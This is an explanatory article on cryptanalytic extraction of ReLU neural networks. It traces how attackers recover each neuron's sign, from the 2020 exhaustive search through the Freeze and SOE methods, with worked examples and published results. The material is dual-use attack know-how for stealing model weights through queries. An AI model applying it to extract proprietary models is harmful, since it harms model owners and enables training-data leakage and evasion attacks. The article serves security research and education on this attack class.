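# Recovering Neuron Signs: How Cryptanalytic Extraction of ReLU Networks Became Polynomial-Time

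## What a neuron's sign is and why an attacker needs it

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model without being able to look inside it. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and works out the weights from them. Owners have reasons to keep those weights secret. Training is expensive, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that anyone who has the weights can more easily extract private training data from the model or build inputs that evade a spam filter.

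They treated extraction as a cryptanalysis problem. A cipher is an algorithm with a secret key, and in a chosen-plaintext attack the analyst picks messages, looks at their encryptions and tries to compute the key. A neural network's weights correspond to the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and nobody designs neural networks to withstand them.

The 2020 attack computes each neuron's weights up to an unknown factor. Only the sign of that factor matters, and in the general case the attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer to find the right one. Much of the later work has gone into finding this one bit per neuron with less computation.

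### The network and the attacker

A fully connected ReLU network sends a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Layer i computes

f_i(x) = A^(i) x + b^(i),

where the matrix A^(i) holds the weights and the vector b^(i) the biases. Each row of the matrix, together with one entry of b^(i), belongs to one neuron. After every layer except the last comes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. The usual shorthand for an architecture lists the widths in order, so 3072-256^(8)-10 means 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs.

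A neuron is active at a given input if its value before the ReLU is positive, and inactive if that value is negative. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network with inputs x and y whose three first-layer neurons have the values x + y + 1, x − y − 2 and 0.5x + 2y − 5 before the ReLU. At the input (2, 2), these values are 5, −2 and 0. The first neuron is active, the second is inactive and the third is exactly on its boundary, so the next layer receives 5, 0 and 0.

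If an input changes too little to switch any neuron on or off, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the network computes a single affine function Γx + β. The network is nonlinear only where a neuron switches, and the attack exploits this.

Carlini and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who knows the architecture, can submit any real vector as input (even one that doesn't resemble a real image), and sees the network's numerical output without rounding or post-processing. The network computes in 64-bit floating point. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels this raw-output setting S5, at the opposite end of a scale from S1, the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted class.

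Precision matters because the attacker keeps subtracting outputs that are almost equal. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10^−6 in the first layer's weights grew to 10^−4 in the second, enough to ruin the extraction of the third. They solved this by refining each layer before extracting the next. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, assume infinite precision in their analysis but used 64-bit arithmetic in practice. They warn that much deeper networks may need more precision.

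Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that class probabilities work as well as raw scores, since the softmax function is smooth and leaves the abrupt changes visible. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture. Carlini and colleagues regard only the assumption about the activation function as fundamental. The function must be piecewise linear, like ReLU and its relatives, because the attack relies on the corners where the pieces meet, which a sigmoid lacks.

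### What counts as a copy

The attacker's aim is a network that behaves like the original. Carlini and colleagues call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

They chose S to be the cube of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. On S, the outputs of their copy of a 100,000-parameter digit classifier differed from the original's by at most 2^−25. Liu and colleagues divide the difference by f(x), which makes ε a relative error. Under either definition, the guarantee applies only to inputs in S.

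Behaviour is also the most that queries can pin down, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. Shuffle the neurons of a layer, shuffle the next layer's weights to match, and no output changes. Positive rescaling is just as invisible. For any c > 0,

ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z),

so one can multiply a neuron's weights and bias by c and divide by c every weight that carries its output onward. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and enters the output with weight 3. Then

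3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) = ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3) = 6·ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ + ½),

and an attacker who recovers any of these has recovered the function. In a layer-by-layer attack this needs no extra effort. The attacker extracts the next layer as seen through the rescaled neurons, so its weights come out divided by the same factors, and, as Liu and colleagues explain, the extracted output layer finally forces everything to the right scale.

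Canales-Martínez and colleagues add degenerate cases in which the function leaves more of the parameters undetermined, such as when two identical neurons could be merged, or when every neuron in the next layer multiplies a neuron's output by zero. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of parameters that the function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling. They also show that the set of functions such an architecture can represent has as many dimensions as there are parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron, because each hidden neuron has a free positive scaling factor. However, they also construct an open set of networks that have further redundancies even though no neuron is superfluous, so the parameters are determined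 up to reordering and rescaling for many networks but not all.

Changing a neuron's outgoing weights cannot undo multiplying its pre-activation z by a negative factor, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive.

### From a kink to a signature

Along a straight line through the input space, the network's output forms a chain of straight segments, and at each corner some neuron switches on or off. An input at which exactly one neuron's value is zero is a critical point of that neuron. To find one, the attacker compares the output's slope at the two ends of an interval. If the slopes differ, the interval contains at least one corner, which the attacker can locate by repeated halving.

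At a critical point x* the attacker measures how sharply the output bends in a direction Δ. With a small step ε, this is the second difference

f(x* + εΔ) + f(x* − εΔ) − 2f(x*).

Every neuron other than the critical one stays in its state over so short a distance, so its contribution is linear and cancels. The critical neuron contributes on one side of x* and is silent on the other, and its share survives. Liu and colleagues write the result, for a first-layer neuron with weight vector a, as

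c·|a·Δ|,

where the constant c depends on the step and on the neuron's output coefficient, the factor by which a small change in the neuron's value reaches the output.

The attacker does not know c, but it is the same for every direction at that critical point, so dividing one direction's measurement by another's removes it. The absolute value hides the sign of a·Δ, but a third measurement shows whether it matches the sign of a·Δ₀. The bend along Δ + Δ₀ equals the sum of the two separate bends if the signs match and is smaller if they are opposite. The attacker can therefore determine the sign of every weight relative to one reference weight, which leaves one unknown sign for the whole neuron instead of one for each weight.

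The list of ratios (1, a₂/a₁, a₃/a₁, …) is the neuron's signature. The bias follows from x*, because the neuron's value there is zero. The recovered weights and bias are an unknown multiple of the true ones, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues call the sign of that multiple the sign of the neuron.

An attacker who has fully recovered the first layer, including its signs, can compute the second layer's input for any network input and then attack the second layer as if it were the first. The attack repeats this step, called peeling off a layer, until only the output layer remains. Signatures are harder to recover in deeper layers. The attacker can no longer change one coordinate of the layer's input at a time, so recovering each signature requires solving a system of linear equations. Inactive neurons in the previous layer also output zero, so one critical point usually reveals only part of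 a signature, and the attacker has to merge parts from several points. The problem of finding each neuron's sign is the same at every depth.

### Two candidates with one kink

Return to the neuron 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and suppose that it is the whole network. The point (0, 1) is critical, since 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The second difference along x₁ is 6ε and along x₂ it is 3ε, so the weights have sizes in the ratio 2 to 1. Along the diagonal (1, 1) it is 3ε. Weights of equal sign would have given 9ε, so the signs are opposite and the signature is (1, −½). The neuron's value must vanish at (0, 1), which gives a bias of ½ on the same scale. Multiplied by two, the boundary is the line

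2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0.

Two neurons fit this description. One computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and is active at (1, 0), where its value is 3. The other, its mirror image, computes ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is inactive at (1, 0) and active at (−1, 0). Both have the same boundary line.

It is tempting to think that a closer look at the kink would separate them. The reason it cannot is a one-line identity, which holds for every number z:

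ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

With z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, the two candidates' contributions to the output differ by 3z = 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. This difference is affine, so its second difference is zero in every direction and the two kinks are exactly equal. Measuring more precisely or in more directions therefore will not tell the candidates apart. Checking whether the output bends upward or downward will not help either, because an upward bend only shows that the neuron's output coefficient is positive, which is true for both candidates.

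In this one-neuron network the attacker can simply look at the output. It is 9 at (1, 0) and 0 at (−1, 0), so the neuron is active on the side of (1, 0). A real network spoils this, because the other neurons contribute too. Say that near the critical point they add x₁ + 5x₂. The output then has slope (1, 5) on the inactive side. On the active side the neuron adds 3·(2, −1), which makes (7, 2). The attacker measures both slopes accurately and still has two explanations for them:

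- The other neurons supply (1, 5), and the target neuron adds (6, −3) on the side where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is positive.
- The other neurons supply (7, 2), and the mirror-image neuron adds (−6, 3) on the opposite side.

Both reproduce every output near (0, 1). The attacker has to determine the sign from the slopes, combined with some knowledge of what the other neurons contribute. The simplest case is an input movement that changes the target neuron's value and leaves every other neuron in its layer unchanged, so the output changes only on the side where the target neuron is active. Whether such a movement exists depends on how much freedom the earlier layers leave the attacker, and in deep networks they often leave too little.

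### What a wrong sign does to the next layer

If an attacker guesses a neuron's sign wrong and peels off the layer, they compute the wrong inputs for the next one. Each next-layer neuron that receives w·ReLU(z) in the real network receives w·ReLU(−z) in the attacker's version, and by the identity above, the two differ by w·z. This term is linear in the peeled layer's input, but in a fully connected network without skip connections, the next layer receives only the peeled layer's output after the ReLU.

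A small case shows the damage. Keep z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, add a second first-layer neuron with the value v = x₁ + x₂, and let a second-layer neuron compute

3·ReLU(z) + ReLU(v) − 5.

Suppose the attacker has found three of its critical points and has the wrong sign for z.

| Critical point (x₁, x₂) | True first-layer outputs | Outputs with the sign of z flipped |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1.4 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |
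| (1, 2.5) | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 3.5 |
| (1, 4) | 0 and 5 | 1 and 5 |

At each critical point the second-layer neuron's value is zero, so the attacker looks for weights w₁, w₂ and a bias b with w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b = 0 for all three pairs (h₁, h₂). The true outputs give w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1, b = −5, or a multiple of these values. With the flipped sign, the points (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 2.5) give 0.8w₂ + b = 0 and 3.5w₂ + b = 0, which forces w₂ and b to zero. The point (1, 4) then forces w₁ to zero as well, so no neuron fits all three points. The attacker can detect the wrong sign only because the points lie on both sides of the line z = 0. With the first two alone, the attacker could have kept a nonzero w₁ and missed the error.

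Carlini and colleagues state the general version. If an attacker has critical points of one neuron that cover both sides of every neuron in the previous layer, a solution exists for that layer's correct signs but, "with overwhelming probability", not for wrong ones.

The qualification about probability is needed, because several wrong signs can cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three hidden neurons:

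ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

is the same function as

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The second network has all three signs reversed. Each reversal leaves a linear term behind, but the three terms add up to the constant −4, which the output bias offsets. An attacker who returned this network would therefore have a perfect copy of the first network's function, even though every sign would be wrong.

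But this happens only if the weight vectors of the reversed neurons, each multiplied by its outgoing weight, sum to exactly zero, which is impossible with a single working neuron. If the layer feeds several neurons, the sum must be zero for each of them. Ramakrishnan proves for networks with one hidden layer that parameters without such extra symmetries are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given network. Trained weights are unlikely to cancel exactly, and the attacks treat every sign as a bit that must be recovered correctly.

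The attacker doesn't need a separate step to recover signs for the output layer, because no ReLU follows it and solving linear equations gives its weights with their signs. For a hidden layer of d neurons, there are 2^d possible layers with the same signatures, and the attacker can identify the right one by testing them against the next layer's equations.

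## The 2020 attack and its search over all sign combinations

Carlini and colleagues recover signs in two ways. If the attacker can set a layer's values freely, two extra queries per neuron are enough. If not, the attacker tries every combination of signs in the layer. The first method usually works only in the first few layers, so for most networks the search determines how much computation the attack needs.

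### Moving one neuron and holding the others still

An example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose values before the ReLU are z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and v = x₁ + x₂. Its output is 3·ReLU(z) + ReLU(v). The attacker knows both neurons up to sign and wants the sign of the one that computes z.

They start at (0, 1), where z = 0 and v = 1, and look for an input change Δ that raises z by 1 and leaves v alone. This gives two linear equations,

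2Δ₁ − Δ₂ = 1 and Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 0,

with the solution Δ = (⅓, −⅓). The network's output is 1 at the starting point, 4 after a step of +Δ and 1 after a step of −Δ. The output moved on the side where the attacker's version of the neuron is positive, so that version has the right sign. Had the attacker been working with the mirror image, −2x₁ + x₂ − 1, the same calculation would have given the opposite Δ. The output would have stayed at 1 on the side where the neuron was supposed to be active, and the attacker would have multiplied its weights and bias by −1.

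The attacker does not need to know the sign of v for this, because keeping v constant also keeps −v constant. The attacker can therefore find each neuron's sign without knowing any of the others, so the work grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of sign combinations.

In general, let h be the vector of the layer's values at a critical point of neuron i, and let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The attacker computes two preimages, meaning inputs at which the layer takes the values h + e_i and h − e_i. Since h_i is zero,

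ReLU(h − e_i) = ReLU(h),

so one of the two inputs has to produce exactly the same output as the critical point. If it is the preimage of h − e_i, the guessed sign is right. If it is the preimage of h + e_i, the guess is wrong.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues later named this method Freeze and described a version that does not need a critical point. At any input x, the attacker makes a small change to x that alters only neuron k's value before the ReLU. The neuron is active at x if the output changes and inactive if it doesn't. The attacker already knows the neuron's boundary and which side of it x lies on, so knowing whether the neuron is active reveals its sign.

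Freeze requires the attacker to solve one system of linear equations per neuron. For the 784-128-1 network, the largest in the 2020 paper, Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate the work at 128 × 784³, or about 6 × 10^10 steps. Trying every combination of 128 signs would take 2^128 guesses, about 3 × 10^38. (Their own method, SOE, is cheaper still, because it solves one system for the whole layer.)

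### Why Freeze fails in deeper layers

In the first layer, the equations have a solution for every neuron as long as the layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs and no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. In deeper layers, comparing widths is not enough to guarantee a solution, because the attacker controls only the network's input, which passes through ReLUs before it reaches those layers.

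Carlini and colleagues call a network "sufficiently contractive" at a layer if every vector of layer values close enough to zero has an input that produces it. This is only possible if no layer up to that point is wider than the one before. But narrowing alone does not guarantee it, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. An attacker working backwards from the values they want in one layer must find non-negative outputs for each earlier layer until they reach an input. They can try this without sending any queries, using the layers they have already extracted. If they find no such input, they fall back on the search.

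Canales-Martínez and colleagues explain the failure by counting the independent directions in which the attacker can move a layer's input. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a small change Δ to the network's input changes the input of layer i by FΔ. The matrix F is the product of the earlier layers' weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. Its rank is the number of independent directions, which they call the layer's degrees of freedom.

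A second layer added to the small network shows what an inactive neuron costs. Write h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(v), and let the new layer's two neurons have the values

p = 3h₁ + h₂ − 5 and q = h₁ − h₂ + 2.

At the input (1, 1), both first-layer neurons are active, with z = v = 2. The attacker can raise h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, which changes p but not q, so Freeze works. At (−1, 2), z is −3, so h₁ stays at zero under every small input change and the attacker can only change h₂. Raising h₂ by t raises p by t and lowers q by t, so the attacker cannot change p alone.

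Later layers cannot restore the lost direction, because a product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors. Even if the next layer had a thousand neurons, the attacker could only change their values together, along a single line.

Although about half the neurons in each layer are inactive, the degrees of freedom shrink more slowly than they would by halving at every layer, from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and so on. This is because each weight matrix mixes the surviving directions before the next ReLUs act on them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons per layer. Suppose that after the first layer the attacker can move only along a line, and that one of the next layer's two neurons is inactive. If the weights have turned the line to an angle, setting one coordinate to zero still leaves a line. The attacker loses the last direction only if the line runs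 exactly along the coordinate that the ReLU sets to zero.

They measured the effect on a 3072-256^(8)-10 network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Over 10,000 random inputs, the average rank was 127 after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third and 68 from the fourth onwards. The first layer's ReLUs therefore remove about half of the 256 directions, and the layers after the third remove hardly any more.

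But 68 degrees of freedom are still far too few for Freeze. To move one neuron in a layer of 256 and hold the rest still, the attacker needs 255 degrees of freedom for the neurons held still and one more to move the target. With 68, they can hold only 67 neurons still, so the other 188 generally move as well.

These ranks are averages over random inputs, and the attacker can choose better inputs. If the first layer is no wider than the input, the attacker can usually find an input at which all of its neurons are active, which gives full control over what enters the second layer, as at (1, 1) in the small example. From the third layer on, such an input is much harder to find. About half of the previous layer's neurons are active at a typical input, which gives the attacker just enough directions for a layer half as wide. As a rule of thumb, then, each layer should be about half as wide as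 the one before. A network of eight equally wide layers breaks this rule at every step. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that "almost all interesting neural networks are expansive", meaning that some layer is wider than its input.

### Testing a guess

When Freeze fails, the attacker guesses the signs of all the layer's neurons at once and checks the guess. The check is easiest in the last hidden layer, because only the linear output layer comes after it.

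Suppose that this hidden layer has d neurons. The attacker takes more than d inputs x_i whose outputs f(x_i) they have already observed. They choose a sign for every neuron and compute the vectors g_i that the layer would then output at those inputs. If the signs are right, there are weights w and a bias b with

w · g_i + b = f(x_i)

for every i. The attacker looks for them with least squares, a standard method for fitting linear equations. If the equations have a solution, the attacker has found the signs and the output layer together. If not, they try the next of the 2^d combinations.

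This check doesn't work in earlier layers, because more ReLUs follow and the output is no longer a linear function of the layer's values. The attacker could in principle extract the next layer under each guess and see whether the result makes sense. But each extraction needs new queries, so the number of queries would grow exponentially along with the computing time.

Carlini and colleagues avoid this by using critical points of a single next-layer neuron, where that neuron's value is known to be zero. The attacker first collects many such points. For each combination of signs, they then compute the current layer's outputs at those points and check whether any weights and bias, not all zero, would make the neuron's value zero at every point. The points must lie on both sides of every boundary in the current layer, and there must be more points than neurons in that layer. With d neurons there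 are d + 1 unknowns (d weights and a bias), so d points would always allow a nonzero solution, whatever the signs.

In floating-point arithmetic, even the correct guess leaves a small error instead of an exact zero, which is another reason the attacker needs precise weights. Carlini and colleagues report that their refinement step reduced the relative error in an extracted layer's weights from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better.

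### Collecting the points without knowing the signs

The attacker has to gather these critical points before knowing any sign in the current layer. This is possible because a neuron and its mirror image have the same boundary.

The attacker begins by searching along random lines for kinks, as in the signature step. Some kinks belong to the current layer or to layers the attacker has already extracted. The attacker can recognise these by computing the neurons' values at each kink, since one of them will be zero. The remaining kinks come from the next layer or from deeper ones.

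To tell these apart, the attacker uses the shape of the surface that a neuron's critical points form in the input space. For a next-layer neuron, this surface is flat until it meets the boundary of a neuron in the current layer or an earlier one, where it bends. The attacker can calculate the distance to the next bend in any direction from the layers extracted so far, without querying the network. They then query it to check that the critical points continue in a straight line up to that distance and leave the line beyond it. The surface of a neuron in a deeper layer also bends at boundaries the attacker doesn't know yet, so it will usually fail the check.

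One such point is only a start, because the attacker needs points on both sides of every boundary in the current layer. They get them by following the surface around its bends:

1. From a known critical point, the attacker moves along the flat surface to the next bend. There two neurons have the value zero, the one they are following and the one whose boundary causes the bend.
2. They place a small square around this point and search its edges for kinks. Each of the two surfaces crosses the edges twice, which makes four kinks.
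3. They double the size of the square until a further kink appears, which means that it has reached a third neuron's boundary.
4. From the largest square they reached, they discard the crossings of the neuron that caused the bend and continue from the point where the followed surface leaves on the far side.

The new point is still critical for the same next-layer neuron, but it lies on the other side of one boundary. An attacker who chose directions at random would eventually cross every boundary in the layer, but only after a great many queries. Carlini and colleagues instead compared 1,000 random directions at each step and took the one that led closest to a boundary they had not yet crossed. They say this cut the number of queries by several orders of magnitude.

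### Few queries, exponential work

Once the attacker has the points, they can test every combination of signs against them on their own computer, so each guess takes computing time but no further queries to the network. Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as requiring a linear number of queries and exponential work in the width of the layer. Attacks on ciphers often work similarly. The analyst collects a few messages and their encryptions, then tries keys offline.

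The attacker confirms the signs of each layer before moving on to the next, so the exponent depends on the width of one layer, not the total number of neurons. For eight layers of 256 neurons, the search takes at most 8 × 2^256 guesses, whereas guessing all the signs at once would take up to 2^2048. The number of guesses therefore grows linearly with depth but still exponentially with width.

### The networks extracted in 2020

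Carlini and colleagues reported results for six architectures. The last column of the table gives their upper bound on the difference between the outputs of the original and the copy.

| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 2 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 |
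| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 420 | 2^17.1 | 2^−38.7 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 |

Extracting the 784-128-1 network, which was trained to recognise handwritten digits, took about three million queries and less than an hour. An earlier attack by Jagielski and others needed fewer than half as many queries on the same architecture, but its copy's outputs could be wrong by up to 2^5.1, or about 34. Rolnick and Körding's attack used 2^22 queries on the 10-10-10-1 network, 64 times as many as the new attack, and failed in all ten attempts on 10-20-20-1.

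The output errors in the table are bounds because computing the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. Carlini and colleagues usually matched the extracted neurons with the true ones and calculated how much the remaining differences in the weights could affect the output. For some networks they could not match the neurons, even though the extracted and original networks agreed to within 2^−45 on nearly all of a billion test inputs. They suspected that reordering and rescaling neurons were not the only ways to rewrite the same function, which would also explain why their second method of bounding the error compared the functions directly.

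The digit network's signs were easy to recover, although it looks like the hardest case in the table. Nearly all of its 100,480 parameters are weights between the 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Because that layer is much narrower than the input, the attacker can use Freeze instead of searching through 2^128 sign combinations, which would be infeasible.

By contrast, 10-20-20-1 has only 420 parameters, but its first hidden layer has twice as many neurons as the network has inputs. Freeze cannot work there, so the attacker has to search up to 2^20 sign combinations. The 80-40-20-1 network, the largest with more than one hidden layer, halves its width at each hidden layer, as the rule of thumb requires. Searching its 40-neuron layer instead would take up to 2^40 guesses, about a trillion.

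The evidence from 2020 covers two networks with a single hidden layer, the larger with about 100,000 parameters, and four tiny deeper ones. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add that the small networks had been trained on random data, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on deep networks trained for a real task. Liu and colleagues put the attack's practical limit at three layers. They attribute this limit to the signature step as well as sign recovery, because the loss of rank that makes Freeze fail also leaves too little information in the equations for deeper signatures, so the attack returns wrong weights. Attacks published since 2024 have gone well beyond these sizes.

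### How quickly the search grows

A layer of 10 neurons has 2^10 = 1,024 sign combinations, and a layer of 20 has 2^20, or about a million. A computer can test all the combinations in either case. Each layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 256 neurons, which gives 2^256 combinations, or about 10^77. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take more than 10^60 years.

The number of sign combinations doubles with each added neuron. A layer of 25 neurons has 2^25 combinations, about 34 million, and a layer of 30 has 2^30, about a billion, so adding five neurons means 32 times as many guesses.

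In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) describe the earlier cryptanalytic attacks as very time-consuming and infeasible for larger and deeper networks trained on standard benchmarks.

Faster computers would have helped very little, because a machine a thousand times faster can search a layer with only ten more neurons in the same time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues give the example of taking the 10-20-20-1 network, making every layer ten times as wide and adding another hidden layer. The resulting network, 100-200^(3)-10, is still small by ordinary standards, but the estimated number of guesses per layer rises from 2^20 to 2^200.

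## Recovering a whole layer's signs by solving linear equations

The search over 2^d combinations tests all of a layer's signs at once, so a guess with one wrong sign fails just like a guess with fifty. At the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT in 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed that in some layers the attacker can instead compute every sign by solving one system of linear equations, with about as many equations as the layer has neurons.

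They describe two such methods. The first, SOE (short for "system of equations"), works in the first two hidden layers of many networks. The second works only in the last hidden layer. For the layers in between, they use the neuron wiggle, a statistical method.

Both methods start after the signature step, when the attacker knows all the earlier layers, including their signs, and knows each neuron of the target layer up to an unknown factor. They require that no two neurons have the same signature. Otherwise, the two neurons' values would change in a fixed proportion under every input change, and no equation could separate their contributions.

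### From output changes to signs

In SOE, the attacker picks an input x and queries the network there and at x + Δ, where Δ is a change too small to switch any neuron. The change in the output is then a product of matrices:

f(x + Δ) − f(x) = G I A F Δ.

The product, read from right to left, traces the change through the network. F carries the change through the layers the attacker has already extracted, and A is the target layer's weight matrix. I is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of the target layer and a 0 for each inactive one. G is the combined effect of all later layers on one output. If the network has several outputs, the attacker can use just one.

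The attacker can compute AFΔ, the list of changes in the target layer's values, apart from the unknown factors. Call this list y. They know neither G nor I, but both stay the same for every small step from x. The product c = GI is therefore a fixed list of unknown numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. For the k-th step this gives

c · y_k = z_k,

where z_k is the change the attacker observes in the output. A layer of d_i neurons has d_i unknowns, so the attacker needs d_i independent equations.

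An inactive neuron has a zero in c, because its ReLU blocks the change. The attacker can therefore solve for c to find which neurons are inactive at x. They then compute each neuron's value at x from its recovered weights and bias. The recovered sign is right if the value is positive for an active neuron or negative for an inactive one. Otherwise, the attacker multiplies the recovered weights and bias by −1.

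An active neuron could also have a zero in c if the later layers cancelled its effect exactly, but with ordinary weights this is very unlikely for one neuron alone. The whole layer can have zeros in c if all the neurons in some later layer are inactive. The output then doesn't respond to any step, so the attacker notices and picks another x.

### An example with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, whose two neurons have the values

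u = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and v = −x₁ − x₂ + 4

before the ReLU. Its output is 3·ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(v) + 1. The signature step gives the attacker

p = x₁ − ½x₂ + ½ and q = x₁ + x₂ − 4.

The first is half of u, so its sign is right, and the second is −v, so its sign is wrong, but the attacker doesn't know this yet.

At x = (3, 2) the network's output is 16. A step of 0.1 along x₁ raises it to 16.6, and a step of 0.1 along x₂ lowers it to 15.7. The first step raises both p and q by 0.1. The second lowers p by 0.05 and raises q by 0.1. The two equations are

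0.1c₁ + 0.1c₂ = 0.6 and −0.05c₁ + 0.1c₂ = −0.3,

with the solution c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 0. The first neuron is therefore active and the second is inactive. At (3, 2) the attacker's p is 2.5, which is positive, as it should be for an active neuron. But q is 1, also positive, although its neuron is inactive. The attacker keeps p and reverses q.

The solution gives c₁ = 6, which is double u's output weight of 3 because u is twice p. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that unknown factors of this kind, including negative ones, change the values of the nonzero entries of c but not which entries are zero.

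Tang and colleagues write each entry of c as a product of three factors: the neuron's output coefficient, a 0 or 1 for its state, and a +1 or −1 for its sign. The attacker sees only the product, so a nonzero entry shows only that the neuron is active. At (1, 1), where both neurons are active, the same calculation gives c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 2. The second entry is positive even though v enters the output with weight −2, because the reversed sign of q cancels the minus. Knowing that the neuron is active is still enough to determine the sign of q here, since q is −2 at (1, 1), which again means that q has the wrong sign.

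### The cost of SOE

For a layer of d_i neurons, SOE makes d_i + 1 queries, one at x and one for each step. Solving the equations takes on the order of d_i³ arithmetic operations. For 256 neurons, this is 257 queries and about 17 million operations, compared with up to 2^256 guesses in the search.

Freeze needs a separate system for each neuron because the unknown is the input change that moves only that neuron. SOE can use random input changes, and its unknowns are the coefficients of all the neurons together.

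Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered all 128 signs of a 784-128-1 network with SOE in about 6.8 seconds. Their network had random weights, whereas the 2020 network with the same architecture had trained ones. Each neuron had a random unit weight vector and a bias that made the neuron active about half the time.

### Which layers provide enough equations

Extra queries help only if they produce independent equations. Suppose the example network has a third hidden neuron, that its recovered version is x₂ − 1, and that it is inactive at (3, 2). The output near (3, 2) is the same as before, but there are now three unknowns. Divided by the step length, the two equations become

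c₁ + c₂ = 6 and −½c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = −3.

Both (6, 0, 0) and (4, 2, −3) satisfy the equations. In the first solution two neurons are inactive, and in the second all three are active. A third step would not rule out either solution, because with two inputs every step is a linear combination of the first two, and its equation is the same combination of their equations.

In general, the number of independent equations cannot exceed the layer's degrees of freedom at x, so SOE needs at least d_i degrees of freedom. Freeze has the same requirement, so SOE also fails in any layer where Freeze fails.

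Tang and colleagues point out that this requires the input and every earlier layer to be at least as wide as the target layer. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because inactive neurons in the earlier layers remove further directions.

As with Freeze, the first hidden layer is no obstacle if it is no wider than the input.

For the second layer, the attacker needs an input at which every first-layer neuron is active, and they can calculate one. They choose a positive value for each first-layer neuron and solve

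A^(1) x + b^(1) = the chosen values.

A solution exists if the first layer is no wider than the input and its weight vectors are linearly independent. In the two-neuron example, choosing u = v = 1 gives x = (1, 2). With such an input, the attacker fully controls what enters the second layer, so SOE works on that layer if it is no wider than the first.

In the 3072-256^(8)-10 network, such an input raises the second layer's degrees of freedom from an average of 127 to the 256 that SOE requires. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered all 256 signs in each of the first two layers in about 16 seconds per layer.

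The same calculation usually fails for the third layer, because working backwards from positive second-layer values typically gives negative first-layer outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce. So beyond the second layer, SOE depends on the same halving of widths as Freeze.

Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe SOE as usually applicable only to the first layer. This is a fair description of what happens at an ordinary input, where the first layer's inactive neurons already remove too many directions. It doesn't rule out the second layer if the attacker calculates a suitable input first. (Liu and colleagues themselves later extended SOE by combining equations from several regions of the input space.)

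### The last hidden layer

Only the output layer, which has no ReLU, follows the last hidden layer. The output coefficient of a neuron in that hidden layer is therefore its outgoing weight, which is the same at every input.

In earlier layers, the coefficient varies with the input. Suppose a first-layer neuron feeds into a second-layer neuron with weight 3, and the network returns the second neuron's output directly. The first neuron's output coefficient is then 3 where the second neuron is active and 0 where it is inactive. An attacker can measure coefficients in any hidden layer, but in most layers a value measured at one input may be wrong at another.

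With constant coefficients, the attacker can combine equations from anywhere in the input space. In SOE, all the equations have to come from the neighbourhood of one x, and the degrees of freedom there limit how many are independent. Inputs far apart activate different neurons in the earlier layers, so their equations together can determine all the unknowns even if the equations from any single neighbourhood could not.

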